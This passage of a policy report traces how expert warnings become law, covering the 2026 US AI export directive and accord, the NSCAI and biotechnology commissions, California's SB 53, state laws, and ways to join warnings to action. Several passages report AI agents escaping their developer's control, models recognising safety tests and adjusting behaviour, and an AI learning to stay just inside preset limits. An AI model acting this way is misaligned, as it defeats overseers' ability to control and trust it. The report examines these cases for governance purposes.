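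Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration in June to let CAISI publish where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American industry. He noted that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had revealed serious security vulnerabilities and so helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He was responding to press reports about the instruction to CAISI, which suggests that even a senator from the president's party had no better source.

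The pause on publication also weakened the government's case in June. Anthropic states that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, federal testers thought more highly of the safeguards than the officials who ordered the restrictions did. But the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic is not a neutral source.

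There is even less reason to keep the August framework secret, because publishing who may apply, how long a review lasts and who decides would not reveal any software flaws. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies outside the briefings will not volunteer for reviews because they know too little about them. Even the companies that attended could not copy or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. Allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

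### The argument over voluntary commitments

The first argument for the administration's approach is legal. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, says in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is as far as a president can go without Congress, since existing security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing a company to submit a model. The June directive is consistent with this because it used a power to restrict exports, not a power to inspect models.

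Officials also prefer the voluntary approach. The June order's opening section credits American success partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing of the accord, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary arrangements are quick. The order came about two months after the announcement of Mythos, and the accord came about two months after the first disclosures of escaped agents. Congress could hardly have passed a law on either in that time. Officials can also change a framework as models change, and the accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

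Critics think these commitments will fail when they become expensive. A commentary in Newsweek, summarised by Newsroom America, argues that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. After the June directive, Anthropic asked for a law allowing unsafe models to be blocked through a transparent and fair process. The law would bind Anthropic too, though a large company that already spends heavily on safety would meet such rules more easily than a new competitor.

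The commitments are also less voluntary than they look. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial institutions. A company that refuses a review knows that the Commerce Department shut foreign users out of Anthropic's models in a single afternoon. That threat probably makes companies cooperate more, which partly answers the critics' objection. But the threat depends on whether officials are willing to act on it, and companies cannot tell in advance what would lead them to do so. A law could state which results justify blocking a model, who decides and how a company can appeal.

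Under the accord, each company pays its own outside auditor, as companies do for financial audits. In finance, however, the law sets the standards, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives can go to prison for false statements. AI audits will have none of these safeguards unless Congress acts, although some states have begun to pass binding rules of their own. The accord also does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so the public may learn in January that all six companies have hired auditors without learning whether the companies' controls work.

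## US expert reports that became law

Some of American experts' advice on AI and biotechnology has become law, by two routes. Congress set up a commission on each technology and put parts of the commissions' advice into its annual defence bill. In California, the governor vetoed an AI safety bill, asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed a narrower law that drew on their advice. The commissions mainly changed federal funding and organisation, while California's law placed duties on AI developers.

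### How the commissions worked

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act of August 2018. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), administration officials and the chairs of congressional committees would choose up to 15 members. They chose people from government, universities and companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle, but no sitting legislators.

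The commission's March 2020 recommendations included a funding table and an appendix of draft legislative language, so a member of Congress who agreed with a proposal had a clause ready to introduce (NSCAI, 2020). After delivering its final report in March 2021, the commission planned to spend six months getting its proposals adopted, especially in the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Most foresight units have no staff or time for this work after publishing a report.

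Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and approve spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call it one of the few "must-pass" bills in *The NDAA*, which makes it useful to members whose proposals would never get a vote on their own. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through this bill.

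Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) through the defence authorisation act for 2022. Its members included sitting legislators, among them Senator Todd Young, who chaired it, and Representative Ro Khanna. They could argue for the commission's proposals inside Congress and vote for them.

### What Congress enacted

The AI commission's record is impressive but hard to measure. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a summary of an article in Wired, credits it with recommendations in "over 190 laws" in 2021. Congress passed fewer than 100 acts that year, so the figure cannot be a count of separate acts. It may count individual provisions, and it does not show what share of the commission's recommendations were adopted. Congress also required reports and briefings on what the Defense Department was doing about the recommendations and how much it was spending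 on each activity (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*). This requirement made the advice harder to ignore but did not oblige the department to follow it.

The biotechnology commission published its main report in April 2025. It made 49 recommendations and wanted the government to invest at least $15 billion over five years, according to giant.fm's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Urges Swift Action*. Members of Congress then introduced a bill to coordinate federal work on biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

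Most claims about this commission's success come from the commission itself. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) reports that Congress enacted a group of its proposals for the Defense Department four months before the main report. In a later statement carried by Capitol Releases, Khanna praised a defence bill, then at the committee stage, for including "many recommendations" from that report. Neither statement specifies how many of the 49 recommendations it covers, and there appears to be no independent count.

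The provisions that passed mostly concern the government's own work. The 2026 defence act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik and colleagues explain that many speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while others require it to write standards for its own use. In biotechnology, NSCEB's list of defence bill provisions includes an extra $157 million for a naval research laboratory.

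The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2026 defence act, comes closer to regulating companies. It restricts federal agencies and recipients of federal grants or loans from using equipment and services from certain foreign biotechnology suppliers (McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025)). Like the DNA screening policy, it works mainly through conditions on federal money. Congress was already considering earlier versions in 2024, so the idea cannot have originated in the commission's 2025 report.

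The subject of the warnings partly explains why Congress was receptive. Both commissions studied dangers such as the misuse of AI in war, but their most prominent warning was that the US might fall behind China. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* summarises the biotechnology commission's message as a choice between harnessing the technology for defence and losing ground to competitors. Legislators can respond to such a warning by funding a laboratory, which few companies will oppose. A safety duty on AI developers would meet more resistance, and the committees that write the defence bill do not normally regulate the software industry.

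### California's veto and the expert group

California tried to regulate developers directly in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The bill would have required developers to assess a model before release, withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, hire an independent auditor and be able to shut the model down.

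A new state board would have written detailed rules. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether people used a model in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) names the three experts he asked for help: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes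 of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

Their working group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and released its final report on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. Because most of the harms they considered had not happened yet, they accepted evidence from simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

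One of their comparisons was with tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on the dangers of smoking. They concluded that governments should learn what companies know and have outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". They also cited developers' own warnings, including OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

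Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early that year, and said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work (Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*). Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto and 15 weeks after the final report. Legislators had already spent much of 2024 on SB 1047, so the whole process took much longer than 15 weeks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

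### What SB 53 took from the report

The report's influence is unusually easy to document. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators credit the working group with "sound principles for policy" and repeat several of them almost word for word. The group had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for transparency. Legislators copied that sentence but removed third-party evaluations.

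| Working group's advice | What SB 53 requires | What legislators left out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Disclosure of how people use the models |
| Report harmful incidents to the government | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most incidents that cause no death or injury |
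| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including those who report dangers that break no law | Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act | Contractors, such as outside testers |
| Encourage independent evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Compulsory audits; legal protection for independent researchers |
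| Make thresholds easy to update and avoid relying on company size | The law covers models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with stricter duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A power for officials to change the thresholds themselves |

The most important part of the law is the safety framework, in which a developer states how it decides which AI abilities could cause a catastrophe and what it does about them. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise binding. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a cautious developer that promises more may take on more legal risk than a careless one. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see the change.

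California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with annual revenue just over $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 15 times as large. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report critical incidents too, but only large developers can be fined under the California law.

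The law defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries came to light after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Without injuries, OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the harm reached the law's threshold for a catastrophe, or if the agents had used deception to get around its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents that had not yet caused harm.

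Legislators made that change and several others to meet opponents' objections. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The three organizations also quoted the working group's warning that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful models.

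They were right that the law departs from the group's advice. It is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He had criticised that bill for covering only the largest models, then signed a law whose main duties apply only to developers with large revenues. The legislature said it did not want to burden smaller companies while they remained behind the frontier. From 2027 the state's technology department will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but legislators will have to pass them.

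Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did and stop competition from weakening those practices. That is a real benefit, but it also means the law asked relatively little of Anthropic. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have let the state penalise a developer for harm its model caused and would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The working group helped produce a safety law that Newsom was willing to sign, but its emphasis on transparency also helped to justify a law weaker than SB 1047.

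### How other state reports treat risk

California's report is unusual among state studies of AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 of these had published reports. It scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they mentioned benefits but no risks.

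The researchers then compared the reports with 65 documents from a database of research on AI risks. Nearly half of those documents discuss AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports do. About 57 per cent of the research documents cover cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with about 16 per cent of the state reports. The state reports gave more attention than the research documents to systems that work less well for some groups of people and systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

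The comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the database consists of documents written to classify risks, while many committees were asking how their state could use AI. The sample of state reports also includes a 2023 California report on generative AI but not the 2025 report behind SB 53. A weakness of the state reports that matters more for lawmaking is that many of their recommendations were too vague to enact. Georgia's committee, for example, urged legislators to keep monitoring and updating state law without naming the laws to change.

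The choice of advisers may have contributed. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. The study does not show that this changed the conclusions, and companies know things legislators need to learn. But a committee that hears mostly from people who sell AI is less likely to ask whether the state should slow its adoption.

### New York and Illinois

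New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law is closer to California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

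Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and its duties also begin at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned before it removed its own audit requirement. Large developers operate across the country, so an audit for Illinois could also reveal problems that affect people in other states.

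### The attempt to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal funding from states that did not comply. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the 2026 defence bill but could not gather enough support. Must-pass bills like this one can carry provisions that few members oppose, but an override of state law was too controversial. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot repeal them. Congress had still not passed a general override by early December 2026.

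Supporters of a single national rule argue that differing state laws waste money and favour companies that can afford large legal teams. They can add that the federal government knows more about weapons and foreign threats than any state, and that Californian legislators should not set policy for the whole country. Companies can handle different deadlines fairly easily, since reporting within 72 hours meets both California's and New York's. Different definitions are harder to deal with, because if each state has its own test for a critical incident, a company's lawyers may spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to tell.

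Defenders of state laws reply that no national rule exists to replace them. The moratorium would have blocked state requirements without creating federal ones. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. Anthropic, which would prefer a federal law, told California legislators that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". California is also better placed than most governments to regulate frontier AI because, by the state's own count in 2024, it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading generative AI companies.

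The two sides are closer than the fight over the moratorium suggests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted states to align their standards and leave room for federal action that gives people comparable protection. SB 53 partly does this by letting state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict. The law also overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risks that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so the state's lawmakers evidently saw the value of uniformity. A federal law with equally strong duties would resolve most of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules. The moratorium would have resolved it too, but it would have left developers without state safety rules for ten years even if Congress wrote none of its own.

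## Where the chain breaks, case by case

California passed a law on frontier AI within about two years of legislators taking up the subject. US officials took 24 years to make suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders. The table compares these cases with responses to other warnings. It uses the date each rule was adopted, even if the duties began later, and leaves out emergency measures governments took once a crisis had started. A dash means no binding rule has followed.

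| Warning | First documented | First binding rule | Lag | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine influenza may cause a pandemic (US) | February 1976 | — | — | Assessment |
| Suppliers could sell the DNA of dangerous viruses (US) | 2002 | Screening policy for federally funded research, November 2026 | 24 years | Rule-making |
| A disease like SARS may return (Singapore) | 2003 | Infectious Diseases Act, already in force | None | Detection |
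| A disease like SARS may reach the UK | 2013 | — | — | Assessment |
| Licensing each factory may not suit made-to-order treatments (UK) | 2015 | Rules on modular and point-of-care manufacture, January 2025 | About 10 years | Transmission |
| Plans for an influenza pandemic will not cope (UK) | October 2016 | — | — | Rule-making |
| Deepfakes can mislead the public (Singapore) | September 2018 | Online falsehoods act, 2019 | About 1 year | Rule-making |
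| Laws on who leads a pandemic response conflict (US) | October 2019 | None before COVID-19 | — | Decision |
| A new coronavirus is spreading (EU) | January 2020 | Regulation on cross-border health threats, November 2022 | 2 years 10 months | Decision |
| The draft AI Act omits general-purpose models (EU) | 2021 | AI Act, June 2024 | About 3 years | Enforcement |
| Offenders are using AI to make images of child abuse (UK) | October 2023 | Crime and Policing Act, April 2026 | 2½ years | Enforcement |
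| Frontier AI may cause severe harm (UK) | October 2023 | — | — | Decision |
| Frontier AI may cause a catastrophe (California) | 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Rule-making |
| Mirror bacteria could escape immune defences (worldwide) | December 2024 | — | — | Decision |
| AI agents need limits and human oversight (Singapore) | January 2026 | — | — | Decision |
| New models can find and exploit software flaws (US) | April 2026 | — | — | Rule-making |

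The last row has a dash because the export directive of June 2026 bound only Anthropic, and only for 18 days.

Each lag depends on its starting date, which is often open to argument. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published histories of asbestos, overfishing and other hazards. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked every author to identify the first credible scientific warning and what the authorities then did or failed to do. Deciding which warning was credible takes judgement. Counting from the advisory board's report instead of Wimmer's warning shortens the lag for synthetic DNA from 24 years to 20.

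Seven of the 16 warnings led to a new rule, with a median lag of two years and ten months. That median understates the delay because it leaves out the eight warnings without a rule, including two British ones that are at least ten years old. For 12 of the 16 warnings, the weakest link was decision, rule-making or enforcement, all of which come after a warning has reached people in government. These labels are judgements, and they probably understate failures of detection, because a danger that nobody noticed would have produced no warning to include.

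### Four explanations for inaction

The simplest explanation, that decision-makers did not know about the risk, explains the UK's neglect of coronaviruses well. Official assessments put the likely deaths from a new non-influenza disease at a few hundred. But it cannot explain the delay over synthetic DNA, because US federal agencies had a clear recommendation for compulsory screening, studied it and chose voluntary guidance.

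Warnings can also reach ministers without persuading them. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, and two colleagues studied warnings of war and mass killing, from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) argues that writers on such disasters overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to give a persuasive one. Experts seldom come across warnings and judge them by their evidence, whereas ministers hear them constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to ask what the speaker stands to gain. The people who persuaded leaders tended to have their trust already, along with a good record, a grasp of their priorities, a similar political outlook and a willingness to take professional risks.

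Meyer found that many warnings were too vague, and recommends stating how likely an event is, when it might happen, how bad it could be and what leaders could do about it today. An epidemic model from Imperial College London seems to have influenced British ministers in 2020 partly because it showed how death rates might differ under each policy. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of illegal images was also concrete, unlike the Government Office for Science's five scenarios. The DNA advisory board named the danger, the remedy and the people who should apply it, but that precision was not enough.

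Some warnings failed because nobody was responsible for the risk. The UK health department never assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice to anyone, and American officials did not know how HHS and FEMA should divide the work of responding to a pandemic. Exercise Cygnus is harder to explain this way, because the health department clearly led on influenza and the government gave the follow-up to a special board, which then went a year without meeting. In 1976 one agency had, if anything, too much responsibility. It assessed the threat, proposed the vaccinations and ran them, and nobody outside the agency had to review the programme at a fixed point.

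Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and several governments share responsibility for frontier AI. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how all these groups would respond together if prevention failed. For example, Mengesha finds no agreed trigger or procedure for responding to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

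People with influence may also have too much to lose by acting. A developer that delays a model loses sales, while everyone shares the added safety, so Mengesha expects companies to spend too little on preparing for failures. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players could avert a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

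California's law fits this explanation, because legislators dropped independent audits to meet opponents' objections. Mirror life does not fit it, because no government has imposed a ban in the two years since the warning, even though few people would lose anything from one. DNA screening no longer fits well either, because the large manufacturers now want a general duty to screen but Congress has not passed one.

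The people who gave the warning may also have lacked legal power or access. The ECDC was in this position in January 2020, and the UK's AI Security Institute largely still is. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six oversight arrangements on six requirements drawn from political theory, one of which is that outsiders can correct, restrict or halt an AI system. Rost grades the UK institute "failing" on this requirement, the EU's AI Act "adequate", and the FDA's regime for medical devices, which includes a power of recall, "strong". Rost adds that if a developer refuses the institute access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. One person made all the ratings, and Rost accepts that six cases cannot show whether oversight is weak because the AI is so capable or because the institutions are badly designed.

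But the Internet Watch Foundation had no power to make law either, and a new offence followed its report within 30 months. The CDC's outside advisers could only make recommendations, yet President Ford announced a national programme two weeks after their meeting. Even a tester with full legal access could still get a misleading result. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour.

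Ignorance explains the fewest rows of the table. Cost and lack of legal power best explain the frontier AI cases, and they reinforce each other because a company that would lose money from a bad test result can also refuse the test.

### Policy windows and focusing events

None of these explanations accounts for timing, such as why a 2006 recommendation on DNA gained political backing only in 2023. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of timing in 1984, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises. Problems compete for officials' attention, specialists develop proposals, and elections and the public mood change what politicians want. These three "streams" run largely separately. When they meet, a policy window opens, usually briefly.

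The DNA screening proposal had been ready for 17 years when concern about AI created an opportunity to act on it. In the UK in November 2026, the institute's letter described an urgent problem and Burnham was willing to act, but the only bill the government had ready covered cyber security, not frontier developers. The US commission on AI had prepared for such moments by drafting clauses in advance.

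Kingdon thought that problems often need a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event, to get policymakers' attention. Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular area or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings, however, seldom lead to new laws despite attracting enormous attention.

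DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against this definition and found that it fit only partly. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and American officials knew of it before most of the public did. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, paying for things like business loans, sick leave and testing, but none of them reformed institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Passing many laws after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a government has learned from it.

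DeLeo and colleagues observe that officials can escape blame for a disaster if people accept that nobody could have foreseen it. That is a reason to be wary of the "black swan" defence that witnesses offered the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is closer to Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual and had an identifiable victim, though OpenAI presumably knew about it before the public did. Hearings, formal questions and a voluntary accord followed, but by early December the UK, the EU and the US Congress had passed no new law in response. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that single events rarely open a policy window and that repeated experience is more likely to. If so, the July escape may matter mainly as one of several such events.

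Mengesha notes that many researchers expect governments to accept costly measures on AI only after harmful incidents or near misses. Waiting for such events is dangerous. Regulators of nuclear power and infectious disease learned to coordinate through decades of accidents and outbreaks, but an AI failure could be more severe and leave less time to respond.

### Hindsight and false alarms

A serious objection to drawing lessons from cases like these is that people remember the warnings that came true. Suppose ministers ignore 50 warnings, and five of the dangers turn out to be real. Inquiries will examine those five and conclude each time that ignoring the warning was a mistake, although it did no harm in the other 45 cases. Such records make early action look wiser than it is. The 1976 warning about swine influenza is the only clear false alarm in the table. Nobody can yet know how many of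 the warnings about frontier AI are correct.

Hindsight can also turn ambiguous information into a warning. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter in a book by Meyer and colleagues, finds that most of the sources writers cite to show that governments ignored ample warning of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda contained no actual warning. A persuasive warning has to make clear what is likely to happen, why it matters to the recipient and what the recipient should do. The UK's 2023 paper on frontier AI was barely a warning by that standard, since it described possible futures and proposed no law. If it doesn't count as one, the UK's delay over frontier AI was shorter than the table implies.

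The European Environment Agency tried to limit hindsight by asking its authors to judge past decisions in the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include.

The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings: science, precaution, innovation*, made a more thorough search. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had alleged needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

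- the 1976 swine flu programme;
- American warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people;
- the US government's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In the rest, regulators had not acted, critics had considered only one of several risks, or a measure against one danger might have created another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not prevent justified precautions.

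The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of heavy precaution, attacked the review in an article published by Cambridge Network. It objected that the review counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it, that the confidence ratings were subjective and that the whole volume was political. The group made at least one mistake, writing that the review considered the evidence on the MMR vaccine unsettled. Hansen and Tickner call the scare an alarm without regulation and report that large studies found no link with autism. But the MMR case supports the group's first objection, because it shows that a false alarm can do harm without any new rule. Some parents refused a safe vaccine because of a warning that health agencies had rejected.

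The count of four false alarms is best read as a minimum. If every unsettled case proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, the total would be about 33 of the 88. Four in 88 is also not a general rate of false alarms, because critics picked these cases as examples of overreaction. The review shows that many popular examples of overregulation are poor ones, but it does not measure how often early warnings are right.

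The cost of false alarms matters as well as their number. Hansen and Tickner put the funding for the 1976 vaccination programme at $135 million, and the losses from the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 at $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half the losses from a pandemic like the one in 1968. Side effects aside, the programme would have been worth the money if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7 per cent.

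But a false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Meyer notes that when COVID-19 arrived, many officials still remembered accusations that the UK had overreacted to swine flu in 2009. Both points are reasons to make early steps cheap and, as Collingridge wanted, easy to reverse.

### Devices for joining warnings to action

Governments have tried several ways to make a response depend less on timing and luck, and researchers have proposed others. The table gives one case for each where it would probably have helped and one where it would not.

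| Device | Would probably have helped | Would probably not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to reply | Exercise Alice, whose 12 actions had no owner | DNA screening in 2007, when agencies considered the advice and chose guidance |
| Triggers agreed in advance | The 1976 vaccinations, which began without a second outbreak | Bioprinting, which has had no sudden event to act as a trigger |
| Rules that regulators can update | California's thresholds, which only legislators can change | US guidance on DNA, which officials could revise but left alone for 13 years |
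| Compulsory incident reports | The UK in July 2026, when OpenAI had no general duty to tell officials about the escape | Exercise Cygnus, whose findings the government already had |
| Legal independence | The US testing centre, which officials reportedly told to pause its public reports | The ECDC in 2020, which could warn governments but not direct them |

A duty to reply takes little effort to meet and lets outsiders see what a government has decided, as ministers' answer to the Regulatory Horizons Council did. But a government can meet that duty by writing that it is keeping its options open. The duty would be more useful if ministers had to accept or refuse each recommendation, name a responsible official and set a date. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer suggests that leaders who reject claims from trustworthy, authoritative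 sources could be held accountable for it. Holding them accountable is easier when the rejection is in writing. The EU's qualified alerts come with a deadline for a decision but no duty to explain it.

Agreeing on triggers in advance, as the EU did with its computing threshold for systemic risk, lets officials make part of a decision before they are under pressure. Mengesha proposes a broader system, a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and a company that ignored its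 own trigger could forfeit a bond.

The registry is only a proposal, but other fields already use parts of it. The International Health Regulations, for example, require governments to pass on certain warnings by fixed deadlines. The hard part is setting the triggers. Mengesha warns that false alarms would damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while triggers set too high would let harm build up unnoticed. Rost adds that an advanced AI system might learn to stay just inside preset limits.

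Rules that regulators can update would help the law keep up with technology. Rost particularly admires the FDA's "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker of an AI medical device describes in advance how the device may change after approval. Any change beyond those limits needs a new review. Rost thinks rules for frontier AI could work similarly, with fixed points at which a developer must go back to a regulator. But the evidence comes from much simpler systems, and when Rost wrote, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices.

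The history of the DNA guidance suggests that a power to update rules should come with a deadline for using it. Flexibility also reduces democratic control. The EU relies on technical standards to spell out parts of its AI Act, and Rost objects that the experts who write the standards decide what words such as "fairness" mean in practice, without the authority of elected legislators.

The value of compulsory incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events in which AI nearly caused harm, while recent regulations tend to define narrower categories tied to harm. California's law is similarly narrow and might not have covered the July escape. Reports of near misses are more useful for early warning because they can accumulate before anyone is hurt.

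The FDA has long collected reports on medical devices. Rost rates the agency's accountability "strong", partly because of its database of adverse events, but notes that monitoring after approval depends heavily on manufacturers reporting their own problems. Reports from AI developers would have the same weakness unless auditors or protected whistleblowers could reveal what a company had left out.

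Legal independence would protect a warning body from the politicians it may embarrass. British ministers created their institute without legislation, and Rost counts two changes to its mandate within 15 months. Its testing software, Inspect, survived the changes and is open source, so other testers can use it whatever happens to the institute. A statute could protect the institute's budget and its right to publish.

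Independence can also make a body less persuasive. Meyer's most effective warners knew the decision-makers personally and shared their outlook, and an independent institute might lose both advantages. The UK institute is part of the government, and Burnham answered its letter within a day. Parliament could keep the institute in government and still give it a legal right to publish findings that ministers would prefer to keep private.
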